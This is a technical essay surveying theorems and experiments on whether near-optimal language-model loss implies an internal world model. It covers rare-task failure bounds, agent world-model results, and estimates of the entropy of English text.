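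$$I(Y;M\mid S) \;\ge\; I(Y;M) - I(Y;S) \;=\; I(Y;X\mid S) - I(Y;X\mid M) \;\ge\; \delta-\varepsilon.$$

So the model's predictions must carry at least $\delta - \varepsilon$ nats of information about the next token beyond what the summary provides. In Chedid's example, $\delta$ is 0.368 nats, so the predictions of a model with a reducible loss of 0.35 nats must carry at least 0.018 nats of this information, about a twentieth of $\delta$.

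A model can get below the threshold using any function of the context that separates enough of the cases, including a lookup table or, as with ACCA and BCCB, looking back at the first letter late in the sequence. A loss below the threshold therefore doesn't establish that the model contains a world model.

### A truth variable with a known value

For natural text, we can rarely calculate $I(Y;X\mid S)$ for an interesting distinction. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2025) constructs an artificial language where we can. Each text consists of a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute, such as "capital of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". Every subject has one correct attribute. With probability $\rho$, both attributes in a text are correct. Otherwise, the generator picks both at random from the set $A$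 of all attributes. So if the first attribute is wrong, the second is random.

Consider two predictors of the last token, both of which have memorised all the facts. One ignores whether the text is truthful. It does best by giving the correct attribute the probability $\alpha = \rho + (1-\rho)/|A|$ and spreading the rest evenly. The other has access to a truth variable, so it loses nothing on truthful texts and $\ln|A|$ on the random ones, for an average of $(1-\rho)\ln|A|$. Ravfogel and colleagues show that the difference between their losses is

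$$\Delta = -\alpha\ln\alpha - (1-\rho)\Big(1-\tfrac{1}{|A|}\Big)\ln(1-\rho) - \frac{1-\rho}{|A|}\ln|A|.$$

As the set of attributes grows, $\alpha$ approaches $\rho$ and the terms divided by $|A|$ vanish. What remains is

$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\ln\rho-(1-\rho)\ln(1-\rho),$$

the binary entropy of $\rho$, which is the uncertainty in one toss of a coin that lands heads with probability $\rho$. It is 0.693 nats at $\rho = 0.5$, about 0.325 at 0.9 and about 0.056 at 0.99.

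A real predictor has to infer the truth variable from the first attribute, and a random attribute is correct by chance with probability $1/|A|$. This makes little difference when there are many attributes. With 512 attributes and $\rho = 0.99$, $\Delta$ is 0.0558 nats, and a predictor that infers the variable can gain about 0.0555 nats.

With many attributes and $\rho = 0.9$, a model whose reducible loss on the last token is below 0.325 nats must respond to whether the first attribute was correct, which is the only information in the first half of the text that would help it predict that token.

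Ravfogel and colleagues then trained small transformers on this language. In their main setting, with one layer, 512 attributes and $\rho = 0.99$, the network memorised the facts within 1,000 batches. By then it gave the correct second attribute a probability of about 1, even when the first attribute was wrong. It took about 7,500 batches, or about a million texts, for the network to start lowering that probability when the first attribute was wrong. At about the same time, a linear classifier became able to separate truthful from random texts using the network's hidden vectors. For thousands of batches in between, the network had the facts it needed to check the first attribute, but its predictions did not depend on whether that attribute was correct.

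The researchers also worked out how a simplified version of the network does it. Attention adds up the vectors for the subject and its attribute. If the attribute is correct, parts of the two cancel, which leaves a shorter vector. A normalisation step then rescales the result to a fixed length, which enlarges the part that encodes the prediction because the vector was shorter. The network therefore becomes more confident after a correct attribute. Nobody could have inferred this method from the value of $\Delta$, and it can differ between networks for which $\Delta$ is the same. In four of five runs with three layers, the network computed the truth variable at the first attribute and copied it forward, while the one-layer network computed it at the second subject.

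The transformers learned the distinction even at $\rho = 0.999$, where it reduces the loss on the last token by only about 0.008 nats, though they took longer to learn it. At $\rho = 1$ every text is truthful, so the distinction can't reduce the loss, and fully trained networks didn't learn it. The simplified network, with its attention fixed, still did. The threshold can therefore show that a model uses a distinction, but a threshold of zero doesn't rule this out.

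In a large corpus, most tokens don't depend on any one distinction. Suppose the truth variable matters for one token in 1,000, with $\rho = 0.9$ and many possible attributes. Ignoring it raises the average loss by 0.325/1,000, or about 0.0003 nats per token, so only a model within 0.0003 nats of the floor would have to use it. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, the fitted floor mentioned earlier allows a reducible loss of up to 0.017 nats per byte. That is over 50 times as large, and the difference is greater per token because a token is usually several bytes long. A model with that much reducible loss could ignore the truth variable completely. If the variable mattered for one token in ten, the threshold would be 0.0325 nats per token.

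Tracking real distinctions may reduce the loss even less. Ravfogel and colleagues looked at 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event was certain to have happened or certain not to have happened. About 2.1% of the events with a definite label had not happened. The probability that neither of two events in the same article had happened was 0.0009, about twice the 0.00044 expected if the events were independent. If we take these figures as the probabilities for a single pair of events, knowing whether one event happened removes only about 0.0002 nats of uncertainty about the other. A whole article provides more evidence than one event, but a model would still gain very little on average from tracking whether events happened.

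Even so, at least one real model responds to this kind of context. Ravfogel and colleagues gave Meta's language model Llama 3 8B simple factual sentences to complete. The model gave the correct answer a probability about 4.5 times lower after two false statements than after two true ones. They also calculated the average difference between the model's hidden vectors for true and false statements at layer 11. Adding a multiple of that difference to the vectors tended to make the correct answer more likely, even after false statements. Changing the context and the vectors and measuring the effect is a far more sensitive test than the average loss.

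Dilution also weakens what a small loss implies about a model's output. As a step in their proof, Cao and Vempala show that if a model's reducible loss is $\varepsilon$ nats per token, no distinguisher that looks at $k$ tokens at a time can have an advantage above $\sqrt{k\varepsilon/2}$. This holds whether or not the model is the best of its size. With $\varepsilon = 0.002$ and $k = 10$, the limit is 0.1. But the advantage is an average over all positions, so a distinguisher that checks something found at one position in 1,000 can't have an advantage above 0.001, even if the model fails every time. For single tokens, the limit drops below 0.001 only when the reducible loss is under 0.000002 nats.

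### How little a long memory can be worth

One natural summary is the most recent stretch of text. Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016) proved in *Prediction with a Short Memory* that remembering facts from much earlier, such as who inherited the house in chapter one, improves predictions surprisingly little on average.

Let $I$ be the mutual information between everything in the past and everything in the future, and let $\ell$ be the number of recent tokens that a predictor can see. The best such predictor gives each token its true probability given the last $\ell$ tokens. Sharan and colleagues show that its average reducible loss is at most

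$$\frac{I}{\ell}.$$

The proof adds up this predictor's losses over a block of $\ell$ consecutive tokens. Let $\tau$ be the position where the block starts. By the chain rule, the information that the text before the block carries about the block is a sum with one term for each token. Each term is the information that the earlier text carries about that token for someone who has already read the block up to there. The whole sum can't exceed the information between past and future. At every position in the block, the predictor's window contains all of the block so far and at least one token from before it. So the predictor is missing no more than someone who has read only the block. In symbols,

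$$\sum_{t=\tau}^{\tau+\ell-1} I(x_{<t-\ell};\,x_t\mid x_{t-\ell},\dots,x_{t-1}) \;\le\; \sum_{t=\tau}^{\tau+\ell-1} I(x_{<\tau};\,x_t\mid x_\tau,\dots,x_{t-1}) \;\le\; I,$$

where each term on the left is the predictor's reducible loss at one position. (If $I$ varies with the position, we take its average.) Dividing by $\ell$ gives the result. Intuitively, if a token surprises the predictor because it has forgotten something, then the token itself carries information about what it forgot. The predictor can use that information for the next $\ell$ tokens.

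The bound is easy to calculate for a hidden Markov model, a process in which an unobserved state changes at random and each state produces tokens with its own probabilities. Past and future tokens are related only through the current state, so $I$ is at most the logarithm of the number of states. With 1,024 hidden states and a window of 1,000 tokens, the reducible loss is at most ln 1,024 / 1,000, or about 0.007 nats per token. This holds even if the effect of the starting state never fades.

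A simple example comes very close to that figure. Suppose a document opens with one of 1,024 equally likely names and repeats it at every 1,001st token after that, and nothing else in the document depends on the name. A predictor with a window of 1,000 tokens can never see the previous occurrence of the name when predicting the next one, so it misses the only connection between distant parts of the document. Each repeat adds ln 1,024, or 6.93 nats, to its loss, which averages 0.0069 nats per token. Sharan and colleagues prove that some hidden Markov models are nearly as unfavourable, in that no predictor with a window of length $\ell$ can beat the bound by more than a constant factor.

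This theorem limits how large the information threshold can be when $S$ is the last $\ell$ tokens. The threshold $I(Y;X\mid S)$ is then exactly the reducible loss of the best predictor that sees only those tokens. A model with a reducible loss of 0.01 nats on a source with 1,024 hidden states could be ignoring everything more than 1,000 tokens back. Its reducible loss would have to be below 0.007 nats, and for many sources much lower, to show by itself that the model uses earlier tokens.

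A low value of $I$ doesn't mean the hidden state is simple, either. Sharan and colleagues cite cases in which a memory that holds everything relevant to the future has to be exponentially longer than $I$. A predictor can leave out a very complicated state with little increase in its average error. They conclude that average error may be a poor measure for tasks that depend on long-range structure. They suggest instead scoring a model only at chosen positions, or giving more weight to less common words, although they think a similar theorem might hold for weighted measures.

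We have good reason not to apply the theorem directly to language models. Its predictor is a lookup table with a row for every possible window, so the table grows exponentially with $\ell$. For a window of 1,000 tokens, nobody could store the table or collect the data to fill it in. A transformer can compute a function of the same 1,000 tokens without a table, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a transformer of feasible size can come close to the table's predictions.

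Sharan and colleagues also show that, assuming certain constraint-satisfaction problems are hard, there are hidden Markov models for which any reasonably efficient learning algorithm needs about as many observations as the table does. That includes algorithms that try to learn the hidden states, so the table's size is no reason to think that training would find the true states instead.

The theorem also assumes that $I$ is finite, and its bound is useless otherwise. In natural text, the information between past and future may keep growing as the text gets longer, because a sentence can depend on something hundreds of pages earlier.

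### When a low loss does recover a hidden state

With strong enough assumptions about the world, a nearly optimal loss determines a model's internal state. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) proves a result of this kind for models used in robotics and driving. In its setting, the hidden state $z$ is a list of numbers that follow a Gaussian distribution. At each step, the next state is a linear function of the current state and an action, plus random noise. The model sees only an observation, such as an image, which an unknown but invertible function produces from $z$.

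The model consists of an encoder $h$, which turns each observation into a vector, and a predictor, which estimates the next vector from the current vector and the action. Its loss is the squared distance between the estimate and the real next vector. A model could reduce the loss to zero by encoding every observation as the same vector, so Zhang and colleagues require the encoder's outputs to follow a standard Gaussian distribution.

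If the loss is at its minimum and two conditions hold, the encoder recovers the hidden state exactly, up to a rotation or reflection. The condition on the encoder concerns how predictable the different directions of the state are. Let $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ be the fractions of the variance that the current state and action predict in the least and most predictable directions. A nonlinear feature of the state, such as a square or a product, can be predictable to at most $\lambda_{\max}^2$. The *spectral gap*

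$$\gamma = \lambda_{\min} - \lambda_{\max}^2$$

must be positive, so that every true direction is more predictable than any nonlinear substitute. The other condition is that the actions in the data vary enough, in every direction, for the model to learn their effects.

Zhang and colleagues then allow the loss to be slightly above the minimum. Let $\Delta_{\text{enc}}$ be the part of the excess loss due to the encoder. If it is small enough compared with $\gamma$, there is a rotation or reflection $Q$ for which

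$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|h(\text{observation}) - Qz\big\|^2 \le C\,\frac{\Delta_{\text{enc}}}{\gamma},$$

where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the system. This is the kind of guarantee that is missing for language models: as the excess loss falls, the internal state has to get closer to the true one. The networks that Nielsen and colleagues constructed show that close predictions alone don't provide it.

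The guarantee weakens as the gap narrows. If $\lambda_{\min}$ is 0.5 and $\lambda_{\max}$ is 0.6, the gap is 0.5 − 0.36 = 0.14. Raising $\lambda_{\max}$ to 0.7 reduces the gap to 0.01, and the same excess loss then allows 14 times as much error in the recovered state. At 0.8 the gap is negative and the theorem doesn't apply. A nonlinear feature of the most predictable direction might then be easier to predict than one of the true directions, so a low loss would be weaker evidence that the model has recovered the true state.

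None of this transfers directly to text. Language models have a cross-entropy loss on tokens, and nothing forces their hidden vectors to be Gaussian. Whatever state underlies a text is also unlikely to be Gaussian with linear dynamics. Assuming invertibility is even less realistic for language, because it means that a single observation contains the entire state. One token contains very little of it, and the threshold examples all depend on information that isn't in the latest token.

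### What a general threshold would need

For a world model in general, the threshold would be the lowest reducible loss that any predictor of a given size can reach without one:

$$\varepsilon^*(N) = \inf\{R(m) : m \text{ has size at most } N \text{ and contains no world model}\}.$$

By definition, every network of size $N$ or smaller with a reducible loss below $\varepsilon^*(N)$ contains a world model. If $N$ is large enough for a complete lookup table, $\varepsilon^*(N)$ is zero, so even a reducible loss of zero does not guarantee a world model.

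The value of $\varepsilon^*(N)$ depends on how complete a world model has to be. If it has to include every distinction that affects the text, a predictor that misses just one doesn't count, even though its loss may be very close to the floor. In the corpus where the truth variable matters for one token in 1,000, a network that ignored that variable but handled everything else perfectly could be only 0.0003 nats above the floor. If that network is within the size limit, $\varepsilon^*(N)$ can be no higher than 0.0003 nats, and a rarer distinction would lower it further. A less demanding definition would give a higher threshold, but it would have to specify which distinctions count.

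It is much easier to show that $\varepsilon^*(N)$ is low than that it is high. If we build a predictor of size $N$ without a world model and measure its reducible loss on data with a known floor, the threshold can be no higher than that loss. To show that the threshold is at least some positive amount, we would need to rule out every predictor of size $N$ that lacks a world model and has a reducible loss below that amount, including ones nobody has thought of.

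Many proofs show that an architecture can't do certain computations, for instance that transformers of fixed depth can't carry out some long sequential calculations. These proofs don't by themselves show that the inability raises the loss. *How Wrong Can a Good Predictor Be?* (2026) points out that the data may never include the cases where the architecture fails. *Constraint-Aware Training* (2026) does derive a lower bound on the excess loss of models with limited depth, but it assumes that these models make errors at a certain rate on every input above a certain size, and its experiments don't establish that assumption.

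*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves a related but stronger result for agents that bet on what they will observe after taking certain actions. If an agent's average results on a suitable set of bets are close to the best possible, its memory must separate histories that lead to different predictions. This result depends heavily on the set of bets. A researcher can choose bets that depend on the distinction in question, whereas in a corpus the distinction matters only as often as it comes up.

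Chedid lists guarantees of this sort for trained transformers as an open problem. They would have to connect the data, architecture and training procedure to the information the network keeps. Nobody has computed $\varepsilon^*(N)$ for language at any size.

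## Rare situations, acting agents and the limits of an average

A model can have a very low average loss and still fail completely on a kind of text that is rare in its training corpus. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, worked out how large such a failure can be. They model training data as a mixture of tasks, where a task is any source of sequences, such as tax forms, chess games or Latin verse. Each training sequence comes from a single task, and the weight $w_\mu$ is the probability that this task is $\mu$. A predictor has to infer the task from the text. The ideal predictor $\xi$ does this by Bayes' rule and has the lowest possible average loss.

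### How much failure a small average allows

Let $\eta$ be a trained model's reducible loss added up over a whole sequence, in bits. For each task, let $G(\mu)$ be the total KL divergence from the ideal predictions to the model's predictions, averaged over sequences from that task. Then

$$\sum_\mu w_\mu\,G(\mu) = \eta.$$

No term in the sum can be negative, so $G(\mu)$ can't exceed $\eta/w_\mu$. But a single task can account for all of $\eta$. With $\eta = 0.001$ bits and $w_\mu = 0.0001$, $G(\mu)$ can be as large as 10 bits.

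A model can almost always fail in a rare situation while its average loss barely rises. Suppose one sequence in 10,000 opens with a header that appears in no other text, followed by ten yes-or-no answers that the header determines. A model that predicts everything else perfectly but gives each of these answers a probability of 1/2 loses 1 bit per answer, or 10 bits on each such sequence. Averaged over all sequences, the loss is 0.001 bits per sequence. If the model answers by sampling from its predictions, it gets all ten right about once in 1,024 attempts. Li and Teng use the same construction in their proof, replacing a predictor's probabilities with uniform ones for a while after a rare opening.

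Even the ideal predictor has some extra loss on a rare task, because it needs evidence to identify the task. This costs it at most $\log_2(1/w_\mu)$ bits, or 13.3 bits in the example. Li and Teng prove that the total KL divergence from the task's own distribution to the trained model's is at most

$$\frac{e}{e-1}\Big(\log_2\frac{1}{w_\mu}+\frac{\eta}{w_\mu}\Big),$$

which is about 37 bits here. The second term grows much faster as tasks get rarer. For a task with a weight of one in a million, the first is about 20 bits and the second is 1,000.

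They also prove that the $\eta/w_\mu$ term is unavoidable in general. Their proof uses Solomonoff's universal mixture, which contains every process that a computer program can generate and halves a process's weight for each extra bit in its shortest program. For infinitely many tasks in this mixture, some predictor within the budget has an error of order $\eta/w_\mu$. The proof constructs these predictors but doesn't show that gradient descent would find them. Suwandi shows that such a predictor can be a finite table of probabilities, so requiring predictors to be computable doesn't remove the problem. Any argument that real networks avoid it has to rely on their size or how they learn.

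Tests that sample tasks in the same proportions as the training data will barely show the failure, because the average of $G$ over tasks is $\eta$. The limit for a family of tasks depends on their combined weight. A hundred tasks with a weight of 0.0001 each have a combined weight of 0.01, so $G$ averages at most 0.1 bits across the family, but it could still be 10 bits for any one of them.

A task's rarity also matters only once the text has revealed the task. Until then, more common tasks share the same context, so errors there add more to the average loss. Suwandi shows that the relevant factor is how much the text so far has raised the probability of the task. If that probability has risen from 0.0001 to 0.01, the factor is 100 instead of 10,000, and the budget of 0.001 bits allows a divergence of only 0.1 bits on predictions at that stage.

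Real models have far more reducible loss than 0.001 bits per sequence. If the fitted floor for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base is right, its reducible loss could be as much as 0.017 nats per byte, or about 25 bits over a 1,000-byte document. Guessing at random among the 256 values of a byte gives a loss at most 8 bits per byte above the floor. The model could therefore guess at random on any kind of document that makes up less than about 0.3% of the corpus and still have the same average loss. Nobody would expect a good model to do this, and testing it on those documents would show whether it does.

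Developers can lower the limit by training on more of the rare text. If they raise a task's share from 0.0001 to 0.01, the limit in the example falls from 10 bits to 0.1. Li and Teng point out that this assumes, without showing, that the model reaches the same $\eta$ on the new mixture. The other tasks then have slightly smaller shares, so their limits rise slightly.

### Contexts that training never visits

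Even a model with zero reducible loss can predict anything in a context that never occurs in training, as in the example of the strings of a's and b's. This hardly matters for a program that only continues text from the same sources, but it matters much more for an agent that uses the model to plan, because the agent's own actions determine which contexts come up.

Suwandi extends the bound to this case. Let $\kappa$ be the largest ratio of how often the agent reaches a situation to how often the training process did. The excess error on a rare task can then be of order $\kappa\eta/w_\mu$, and Suwandi proves that this order is also attained. Suppose the agent always takes an action that the training data contain only one time in 100. The 10 bits in the earlier example can become 1,000 if the model's errors come after both the action and the text that reveals the task. If the data never contain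 the action, $\kappa$ is infinite and there is no limit on the excess error.

An agent that picks actions by their predicted results may seek out the contexts where its model is wrong, because it is more likely to take an action whose result the model overestimates. Underestimating a result does less harm because the agent then avoids the action. Low loss on the original data doesn't rule out such overestimates, since those data may contain few cases of the action.

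Data can also leave the effect of an action undetermined even when every situation in them is common. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026), a paper on robots, considers data in which the situation always determines the action. In some driving records, for example, the driver brakes at every red light. A model that predicts "the car stops" from the red light alone fits these records as well as one that predicts it from the braking. But the first model would predict that the car stops at a red light even if the driver doesn't brake, so an agent that planned with it would have no reason to brake. The paper proves that a model that ignores the action can always fit data of this kind equally well, but it doesn't show that trained networks learn such a model.

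### Recovering a world model from success at goals

Some theorems derive a world model from an agent's imperfect performance, but they assume success at goals rather than a low loss. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent succeeds often enough at a wide enough range of goals, its choices reveal how its environment works.

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ is $P_{ss'}(a)$, and it doesn't change over time. The agent can always see the current state and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of steps or a choice between several sequences. One sequence might be getting to the kitchen, pressing a switch and having the light come on next. The depth $n$ of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. An agent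 has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ if its chance of achieving each goal up to depth $n$ is at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best possible chance.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose pushing a door opens it with probability 0.7. A researcher gives the agent a goal that involves first moving left or right and then pushing the door 100 times. The agent achieves the goal if it went left and the door opens at most $k$ times, or if it went right and the door opens more than $k$ times. A competent agent goes right when $k$ is 50 and left when $k$ is 90, and switches at around 70. By varying $k$, the researcher can work out the door's probability from the agent's first moves without observing the door.

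The resulting estimate $\hat P$ satisfies

$$\big|\hat P_{ss'}(a)-P_{ss'}(a)\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a probability of 0.7 and goals of depth up to 101, the error is at most 0.068 if the agent's failure rate is 0.1, and at most 0.205 if it is 0.9. For any fixed failure rate below 1, the maximum error approaches zero as the depth increases, so even an agent that usually fails must encode an accurate model if it maintains that failure rate on deep enough goals.

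The same bound is also weak for rare transitions. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, a failure rate of 0.1 allows an error of 0.0047, almost five times the probability itself. Richens and colleagues conclude that an imperfect agent need not learn rare transitions.

They also show that an agent doesn't need a world model to achieve goals about only the next state. They construct a single policy that achieves all such goals as well as possible whatever the value of a given transition probability, so nobody could recover that probability from the policy.

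The researchers trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions to see what happens when an agent fails completely at some goals. Every agent had a failure rate of 1 on some goals, which makes the theorem's guarantee empty. The researchers could still recover the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the depth of goals at which the agents were competent.

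*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that choose actions partly at random. For the latter, the theorem requires a failure rate below 1/2.

In these theorems, a "world model" is a set of approximate transition probabilities that someone could calculate from the agent's choices. A lookup table that listed a good action for every goal and history would contain a world model in this sense. Richens and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model, for example to plan. The theorem therefore doesn't establish a world model in the sense of an internal state that the system tracks and uses.

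### Average regret

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Aran Nayebi limits the agent's average regret across goals instead of its regret on every goal, and also allows agents that choose at random. Regret on a goal is the shortfall in the agent's chance of success, as a fraction of the best possible chance. The goals are bets like the one about the door, for every combination of state $s$, action $a$, next state $s'$ and threshold $k$ from 0 to $n$. To estimate a transition probability, Nayebi adds up the agent's probabilities of choosing "more than $k$" over all the thresholds, subtracts 1/2 and divides by $n$.

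If the average regret over all these goals is at most $\bar\delta$, then for any $\gamma$ between 0 and 1/2,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|\hat P_{ss'}(a)-P_{ss'}(a)\big| \le \frac{t_\gamma}{\sqrt n}+\frac{\bar\delta}{c(\gamma)}+O\Big(\frac1n\Big),$$

where

$$t_\gamma=\sqrt{\frac{1+2\gamma}{1-2\gamma}}, \qquad c(\gamma)=\frac{4\gamma}{1+2\gamma},$$

and the average on the left is over all states, actions and next states.

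The number $\gamma$ separates clear bets from close ones. When one side of a bet has a chance of at least $1/2+\gamma$ of winning, choosing the other side causes substantial regret, so an agent with low average regret rarely does it. This gives the term $\bar\delta/c(\gamma)$. On a close bet, the agent can choose either side with little regret. But bets are close only when $k$ is near the expected number of successes, and the share of such thresholds shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$.

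With $\gamma = 0.25$, $t_\gamma$ is 1.73 and $c(\gamma)$ is 0.667. For 100 attempts and an average regret of 0.05, the bound is 0.173 + 0.075, or about 0.25, leaving out the $O(1/n)$ term.

An average error of 0.25 is a weak guarantee in an environment with many states. The probabilities of moving from a state to each possible next state add up to 1, so with 20 states they average 0.05. An estimate of zero for every transition would have an average error of only 0.05. An agent that knows nothing about the environment can also meet the condition on regret. It always bets on "at most $k$" and then wanders at random until it has made enough attempts, which it can do because the goals have no deadline. Most of the bets combine an unlikely transition with a high threshold, so "at most $k$" is usually right, and the agent's average regret is below 0.05 in any environment with 20 states. The theorem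 shows that an agent has real knowledge of its environment only if the average regret is well below one divided by the number of states.

A researcher can avoid this weakness, which an average loss also has, by choosing the goals carefully. In the theorems for partly observed environments, Nayebi requires each answer to be clearly right on enough of the bets, so an agent that always gives the same answer can't have low regret. Nayebi also notes that for $n = 1$ an agent doesn't need an accurate world model, and that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

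### Whether the results carry over to text

These theorems apply regardless of how developers trained the agent, so if a language model acts as an agent and succeeds at enough goals of the right kind, its choices must encode a model of the environment. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) has the result closest to language models, a version for agents that carry out intentions stated in language. The model recovered from such an agent covers only the actions that reliably have their intended effect. This theorem also assumes that the agent succeeds at long sequences of tasks, so it doesn't connect a low loss on text to a world model.

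The proofs rely on data that pretraining on fixed text doesn't provide. Each bet tests a single transition at many thresholds, but a corpus contains a transition only as often as people happened to write about it. The network's predictions also have no effect on the text, so it gets no data on what would have happened if someone in a story had acted differently.

On the other hand, next-token prediction demands more than goals about the next state do. An agent choosing an action reveals only which option it prefers, while cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives the correct probabilities. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, argues on this basis that predicting text can teach a model how actions affect the world. Suppose a text records a history $h$, an action $a$ and the observation $o$ that followed. The joint probability is

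$$p(a,o\mid h)=p(a\mid h)\;p(o\mid h,a).$$

A language model learns how people choose by predicting the tokens of their actions, and it learns what those actions lead to by predicting the tokens of the observations. It learns both from the same loss, without goals or separate training.

This argument's guarantee depends on how common the relevant text is. If the outcomes of some kind of action make up a fraction $f$ of all tokens, and the reducible loss is $\varepsilon$ nats per token, then the average KL divergence on those outcomes is at most $\varepsilon/f$. By Pinsker's inequality, the average error in any outcome's probability is at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon/(2f)}$. For outcomes that make up one token in 1,000, guaranteeing an average error of at most 0.1 requires a reducible loss of at most 0.00002 nats per token.

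This covers only actions that appear in the text, in the situations where people took them. Zhu accepts that ordinary pretraining doesn't guarantee reliable predictions about unfamiliar interventions or over long sequences of actions.

Correct predictions about recorded actions can mislead an agent too. Suppose doctors give a drug mainly to patients who look very ill, and the records don't mention how ill they looked. Patients who received the drug may die more often even if it helps them. A perfect predictor of the records would then give death a higher probability after the drug, and an agent that used those predictions to choose treatments would withhold the drug. Suwandi's bounds exclude this case by assuming that whoever chose the actions used only information in the record.

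*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) analyses an idealised universal predictor that has unlimited computing power and predicts actions and observations together. If the environment is deterministic, the predictor eventually gives a probability close to 1 to what actually follows each action in the history. Whether anything similar holds when the environment is partly random is an open problem, and the paper describes it as unlikely.

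Experiments show that passive training can nevertheless teach a model to learn from its own actions. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), agents trained only to imitate experts were able, by experimenting at test time, to discover and use causal links that never appeared in their training data. Language models trained only to predict the next word also generalised strategies for experimenting when the prompt included a few examples and explanations. *From Word to World* (2025) trained language models directly on the consequences of actions in text-based environments. With enough training, they kept track of a coherent state over long interactions, but their robustness depended critically on the range of behaviour in the training data.

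## How far trained models are from the entropy of text

To apply a threshold on the reducible loss to a real model, we need to know the floor. Researchers have estimated it for natural text by asking people to guess letters, by measuring how well language models compress text, and by extrapolating the losses of models of increasing size. Guessing and compression give only upper bounds on the floor. Extrapolation gives a single estimate, which can be too high or too low.

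### Guessing, compressing and extrapolating

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated the entropy of English in 1951 with a guessing game. A person who had seen the preceding text guessed the next letter, and kept guessing until they got it right. Let $q_i$ be the fraction of letters that took exactly $i$ guesses. The entropy per letter is then at most

$$-\sum_i q_i\log_2 q_i,$$

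because someone with an exact copy of the guesser could reconstruct the text from the numbers of guesses alone. Shannon also derived a lower bound, $\sum_i i\,(q_i-q_{i+1})\log_2 i$. With 100 letters of context, the bounds were about 1.3 and 0.6 bits per letter.

The lower bound holds only if the guesser tries letters in order of their true probability. If the text is completely predictable but the guesser tries the 27 symbols of Shannon's alphabet in random order, the lower-bound formula gives log₂ 27, or 4.75 bits, even though the text's entropy is zero. People guess better than that but not ideally, so only the upper bound is valid for their guesses.

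The number of guesses is also a poor measure of how confident the guesser was. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026) point out in *Large language models and the entropy of English* that later researchers got tighter bounds by having people bet on the next letter. A language model in effect bets on every possible next token at once, and its average loss is an upper bound on the entropy if the model hasn't trained on the test text. A model that has memorised a document can encode it in almost no bits, however unpredictable the document originally was.

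The best-known extrapolation comes from DeepMind's 2022 paper on its language model Chinchilla, which fitted the formula

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

to the losses of models with $N$ parameters after training on $D$ tokens. The constant $E$, the fitted floor, was 1.69 nats per token. As *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes, the procedure looks for the five numbers that best match the logarithms of the losses. It starts a search from each point on a grid (4,500 points in the original) and keeps the best result.

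In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data from the Chinchilla paper's plots and found that its published formula didn't fit them. The search for the best-fitting parameters had stopped too early, and the paper had rounded the parameters enough to bias the predictions. Its confidence intervals were narrow enough to require over 600,000 training runs, but DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. When Besiroglu and colleagues refit the formula, the result agreed with the Chinchilla paper's other two methods for choosing model size.

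Even a careful fit assumes that the formula is right. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) describes the evidence for this formula as substantial but lists several alternatives. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula, fitted to small training runs, predicts the losses of larger runs poorly, and that its predictions get worse as the gap in computing power grows. The floor is the formula's prediction for an infinitely large model with unlimited data, so it requires more extrapolation from the evidence than any other prediction.

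### Tokens, characters and bytes

Chinchilla's 1.69 can't be compared directly with Shannon's figures, because it is in nats per token and they are in bits per letter. Badger and Neligeorge (2025), in *Know Your Limits*, give the conversion for a text of $L_b$ bytes that the tokenizer cuts into $L_t$ tokens:

$$\text{bits per byte}=\frac{L_t}{L_b}\cdot\frac{\text{nats per token}}{\ln 2}.$$

The number of bytes per token depends on both the tokenizer and the text. Badger and Neligeorge use a tokenizer with a vocabulary of about 8,000, which averages 3.92 bytes per token on general web pages but only 2.82 on mathematical ones. The tokenizer of OLMo 2, an open model that Scheibner and colleagues use, averages 4.79 characters per token on web text and 3.93 on poetry. A loss of 1.69 nats per token is 2.44 bits per token. That would be 0.51 bits per character at 4.79 characters per token, and 0.86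 bits per byte at 2.82 bytes per token. Changing the tokenizer can therefore change a model's loss per token a lot without improving its predictions.

The number of characters and the number of bytes are nearly equal in English text, but they differ in many other languages because UTF-8, the usual encoding, uses up to four bytes per character.

Losses on different texts aren't comparable even in the same units, because each text has its own entropy. Badger and Neligeorge cite a loss of 0.55 bits per byte for DeepSeek-V3 on excerpts from the Pile, a mixed collection of books, code and web pages. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* reports that the base version of the same model has a loss of 0.53 bits per byte on web text from 2026 and 0.62 on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages from 2019.

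### Longer contexts keep lowering the loss

Shannon thought the entropy per letter levelled off after about 100 letters of context. In 1990 Wolfgang Hilberg argued that Shannon's data fitted a steady decline, roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ for a context of $n$ letters. If this decline continued indefinitely, the entropy per letter of a long enough text would approach zero. Unlike people, language models can play the guessing game with thousands of letters of context often enough to settle the matter.

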